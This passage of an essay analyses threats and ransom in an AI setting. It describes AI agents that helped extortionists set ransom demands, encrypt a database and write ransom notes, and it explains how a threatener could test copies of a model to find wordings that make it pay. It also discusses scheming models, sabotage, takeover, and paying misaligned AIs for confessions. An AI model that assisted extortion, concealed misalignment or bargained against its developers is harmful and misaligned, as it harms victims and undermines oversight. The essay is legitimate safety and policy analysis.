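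The games between copies of the same model bear on the argument that capable agents will avoid conflict if they reason alike. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. One game per model is very little evidence, but the Claude game illustrates that reasoning alike is not enough to avoid conflict, and that each side also has to take the similarity into account when it chooses.

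### Extortion with AI on both sides

In documented extortion cases, people still start the attacks, but language models do much of the work that follows. Israel National News' *How Russian hackers tried to extort $500,000 from an Israeli company* describes an attack in which hackers stole about half a million files and asked an AI agent how much the company could pay. The agent suggested $500,000 and helped draft the demand. The company replied that such attacks typically cost $60,000 to $80,000 and that it was willing to negotiate. The agent took this as a sign that the company would bargain, and advised the hackers to present the payment as "insurance" instead of a penalty. One of the researchers who uncovered the case recommended good backups, but these would not have stopped the hackers from publishing the files.

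AI can also make up for a criminal's lack of skill. Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks* describes a man who filmed his threat in bed, visibly drunk, reading a script that a language model had written. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports a more capable operation. A person chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and supplied the first login details, and an AI agent then broke into a database, encrypted it and wrote the ransom note. The agent took 31 seconds to get from a failed login to a working solution.

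But the victim of that attack could not have recovered its data by paying, because the encryption key was essentially random. The Bitcoin address in the note often appears as an example in explanatory texts, so a ransom might not have reached the attacker either. If such mistakes become common, victims will have more reason to refuse, and gangs that keep their promises will find it harder to get paid.

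Cheaper attacks are a bigger problem for the policies discussed earlier. In the running example, if an AI agent reduces the cost of making a threat from 10 to 1, the break-even payment probability falls from 25 to 17.5 percent. If carrying out the threat also costs only 1, it falls to 2 percent. In either case, the threatener profits on average from a target who pays 24 percent of the time or who settles for 5.

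How often attackers use AI is uncertain. The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* comes from a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by Semperis, a cybersecurity company. It is the share of victims who reported that attackers had used AI, and victims often have to guess which tools an attacker used.

Victims' negotiators use AI as well. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Κυβερνοεκβιασμός* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, describes how Joe Tarraf of Surefire Cyber bargained with the Qilin gang for more than two weeks on behalf of a Montreal retailer that had less than a month's money left. Surefire's AI tool draws on earlier negotiations with various gangs, and it helped Tarraf choose the tone, timing and wording of his messages. He posed as an IT employee, which gave his colleagues time to find out what the hackers had taken. He also got the gang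 to list the stolen files and prove that it could decrypt them. Kidnap insurers use similar knowledge of past cases to keep ransoms low. But attackers can analyse past negotiations too, and a few cases are not enough to establish which side gains more from AI.

### Many copies with one policy

A company can run a million copies of one model, and a threatener can often rent the same model cheaply. This changes how well the earlier policies work.

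Shared policies make it easier for targets to refuse together. Each of the hundred targets in the earlier example hoped that the others would accept the harm that comes from refusing. If they all use copies of the same agent, its developer can make one decision for the whole group. A reputation for refusing is also more useful to a model than to a family that is unlikely to suffer a second kidnapping, because somebody may threaten one of the model's copies every day. But a single payment can damage the reputation of every copy. And if owners can tell their own copies to pay, each owner can again leave the refusing to others.

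Threateners can also test a copy of an AI system before they make a real threat. The closest evidence comes from Oesterheld and colleagues, who estimated how often a model gives in by sampling 20 responses to each scenario. If the true rate is 25 percent, an estimate from 20 responses will typically be off by about ten percentage points, and an estimate from 400 responses by about two.

If a threatener can test an exact copy of a model, that helps a model that always refuses, because he learns that threatening it would waste his money. It also strengthens the case for updateless refusal. In mechanical blackmail, refusing is the better policy only against a blackmailer who misjudges fewer than about one target in a thousand, and someone with an exact copy might be that accurate. He would also be running the target's own decision procedure, so MacAskill's objection to predictions based on nationality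 would not apply.

Testing can defeat a policy of paying at random. Suppose a model pays 24 percent of the time. If chance alone decides each case, a threatener who tests the model will learn only that he would lose money by threatening it. But suppose the model always pays for 24 percent of possible wordings and never for the rest. A threatener who tries 20 wordings on his own copy of the model then has a 99.6 percent chance of finding one that works, and he can use it against every other copy. A target who wants to pay at random should therefore have the draw made outside the model, by something that nobody can test in advance. A model trained to refuse has the same weakness if even a few wordings still make it pay.

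A copy that cannot tell a test from a real demand may have more reason to refuse. Suppose the threatener makes a real threat only after five test copies in a row have paid. Each of the six copies sees the same message, so each should put the chance that its own demand is real at one in six. If a copy refuses, its owner loses 500 when the demand is real and nothing when it is a test, an average loss of about 83. If it and the other copies all pay, its owner loses 100. Even a CDT agent should then refuse. With only three tests, refusing would cost 125 on average, so a CDT agent should pay if it expects the other copies to pay. The calculation assumes that a test copy cares about the real owner's money, and that the threatener gives up after a refusal instead of rewording his demand.

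The insurers' method relies on hiding how much the target can pay. Testing also weakens this method if a company lets an AI agent haggle, because the threatener can practise on a copy of the agent until he learns the most it will offer.

Inspecting a model's training gives only weak evidence that it will never pay a ransom, because the Anthropic experiments showed that good behaviour in training scenarios may not extend to unfamiliar ones. A short program that blocks ransom payments regardless of what the model decides would be easier to verify.

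### Paying an AI to reveal itself

Other proposals involve paying the AI. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris suggest paying misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of their developers, to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. A system powerful enough to take over would probably refuse. But an "early schemer", which conspires against its developers without a reasonable chance of taking over, may have no better option than to accept.

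Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* tells a story about a misaligned model called CoCo-Q. The model never finds an opportunity worth the risk of getting caught, and nobody learns that it is misaligned. In December 2028 its developer deploys a more capable model, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. A deal with CoCo-Q might have revealed the problem in time.

By the cost test, CoCo-Q is not making a threat, because keeping quiet suits its goals and it would do so even if nobody ever paid for a confession. The result of the baseline test depends on which baseline is used. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, the developer is buying information it would never have received, which is trade. But if a model owes its developer honesty, the developer is paying for something it was already due.

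The deal looks different if the prospect of payment changes what the model does. A model that would have reported a flaw but stays silent to sell the information is like the decent man who wants $1,000 to rescue a drowning child. A model that creates a flaw so that it can sell the disclosure is like the man who built the boulder machine. A model that offers to refrain from sabotage for a fee is making a threat if it would gain nothing from the sabotage and would risk discovery.

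Payment could also attract false confessions. Suppose one model in a hundred is misaligned and a developer pays 100 for any admission. If all hundred want the money, they will all confess, and the developer will spend 10,000 without learning which one is misaligned. A reader's comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. If an admission earns 5, evidence earns another 95, and only the misaligned model has evidence, the hundred confessions cost 595. The developer would still have to check that the model had not created the problem in order to report it. According to the comment, a misaligned model may also have no convincing proof, which would greatly reduce the value of the deal.

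Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes paying AIs to cooperate, and suggests that about 10 cents a day might be enough for an AI that dislikes risk. If this sum gives the AI half the satisfaction that controlling everything would, and a failed takeover gives it none, it will prefer the certain payment to any takeover attempt with less than an even chance of success. Such small payments would hardly increase the AI's power, which addresses the concern that ransoms can fund the next threat. Promises to pay are also easy to believe, because the payments cost little and the payer can build up a record of making them.

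If an AI would find a takeover attempt worthwhile anyway, the attempt is not a threat by the cost test, and refusing to pay would not prevent it. But paying only the models that seem dangerous gives other models a reason to seem dangerous too. A developer could avoid this by paying every model the same amount for ordinary work.

The AI also has to believe that it will get the money. *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have a great deal of control over an AI's memories and perceptions, which makes it hard for the AI to check their promises. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. Long-term promises are riskier. A comment on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* warns that a company may not have the power to keep them, and that breaking them would damage its credibility. Some proposals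 would have an independent foundation hold the payment, ideally one that could be sued if its trustees betrayed the AI's interests.

Copying helps the developer, who can make the same offer to a thousand copies of a model. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of accepting, at least one will almost certainly accept, and its evidence may expose them all. But if the developer makes many fake offers to see how its models respond, they have good reason to assume that a real offer is fake too.
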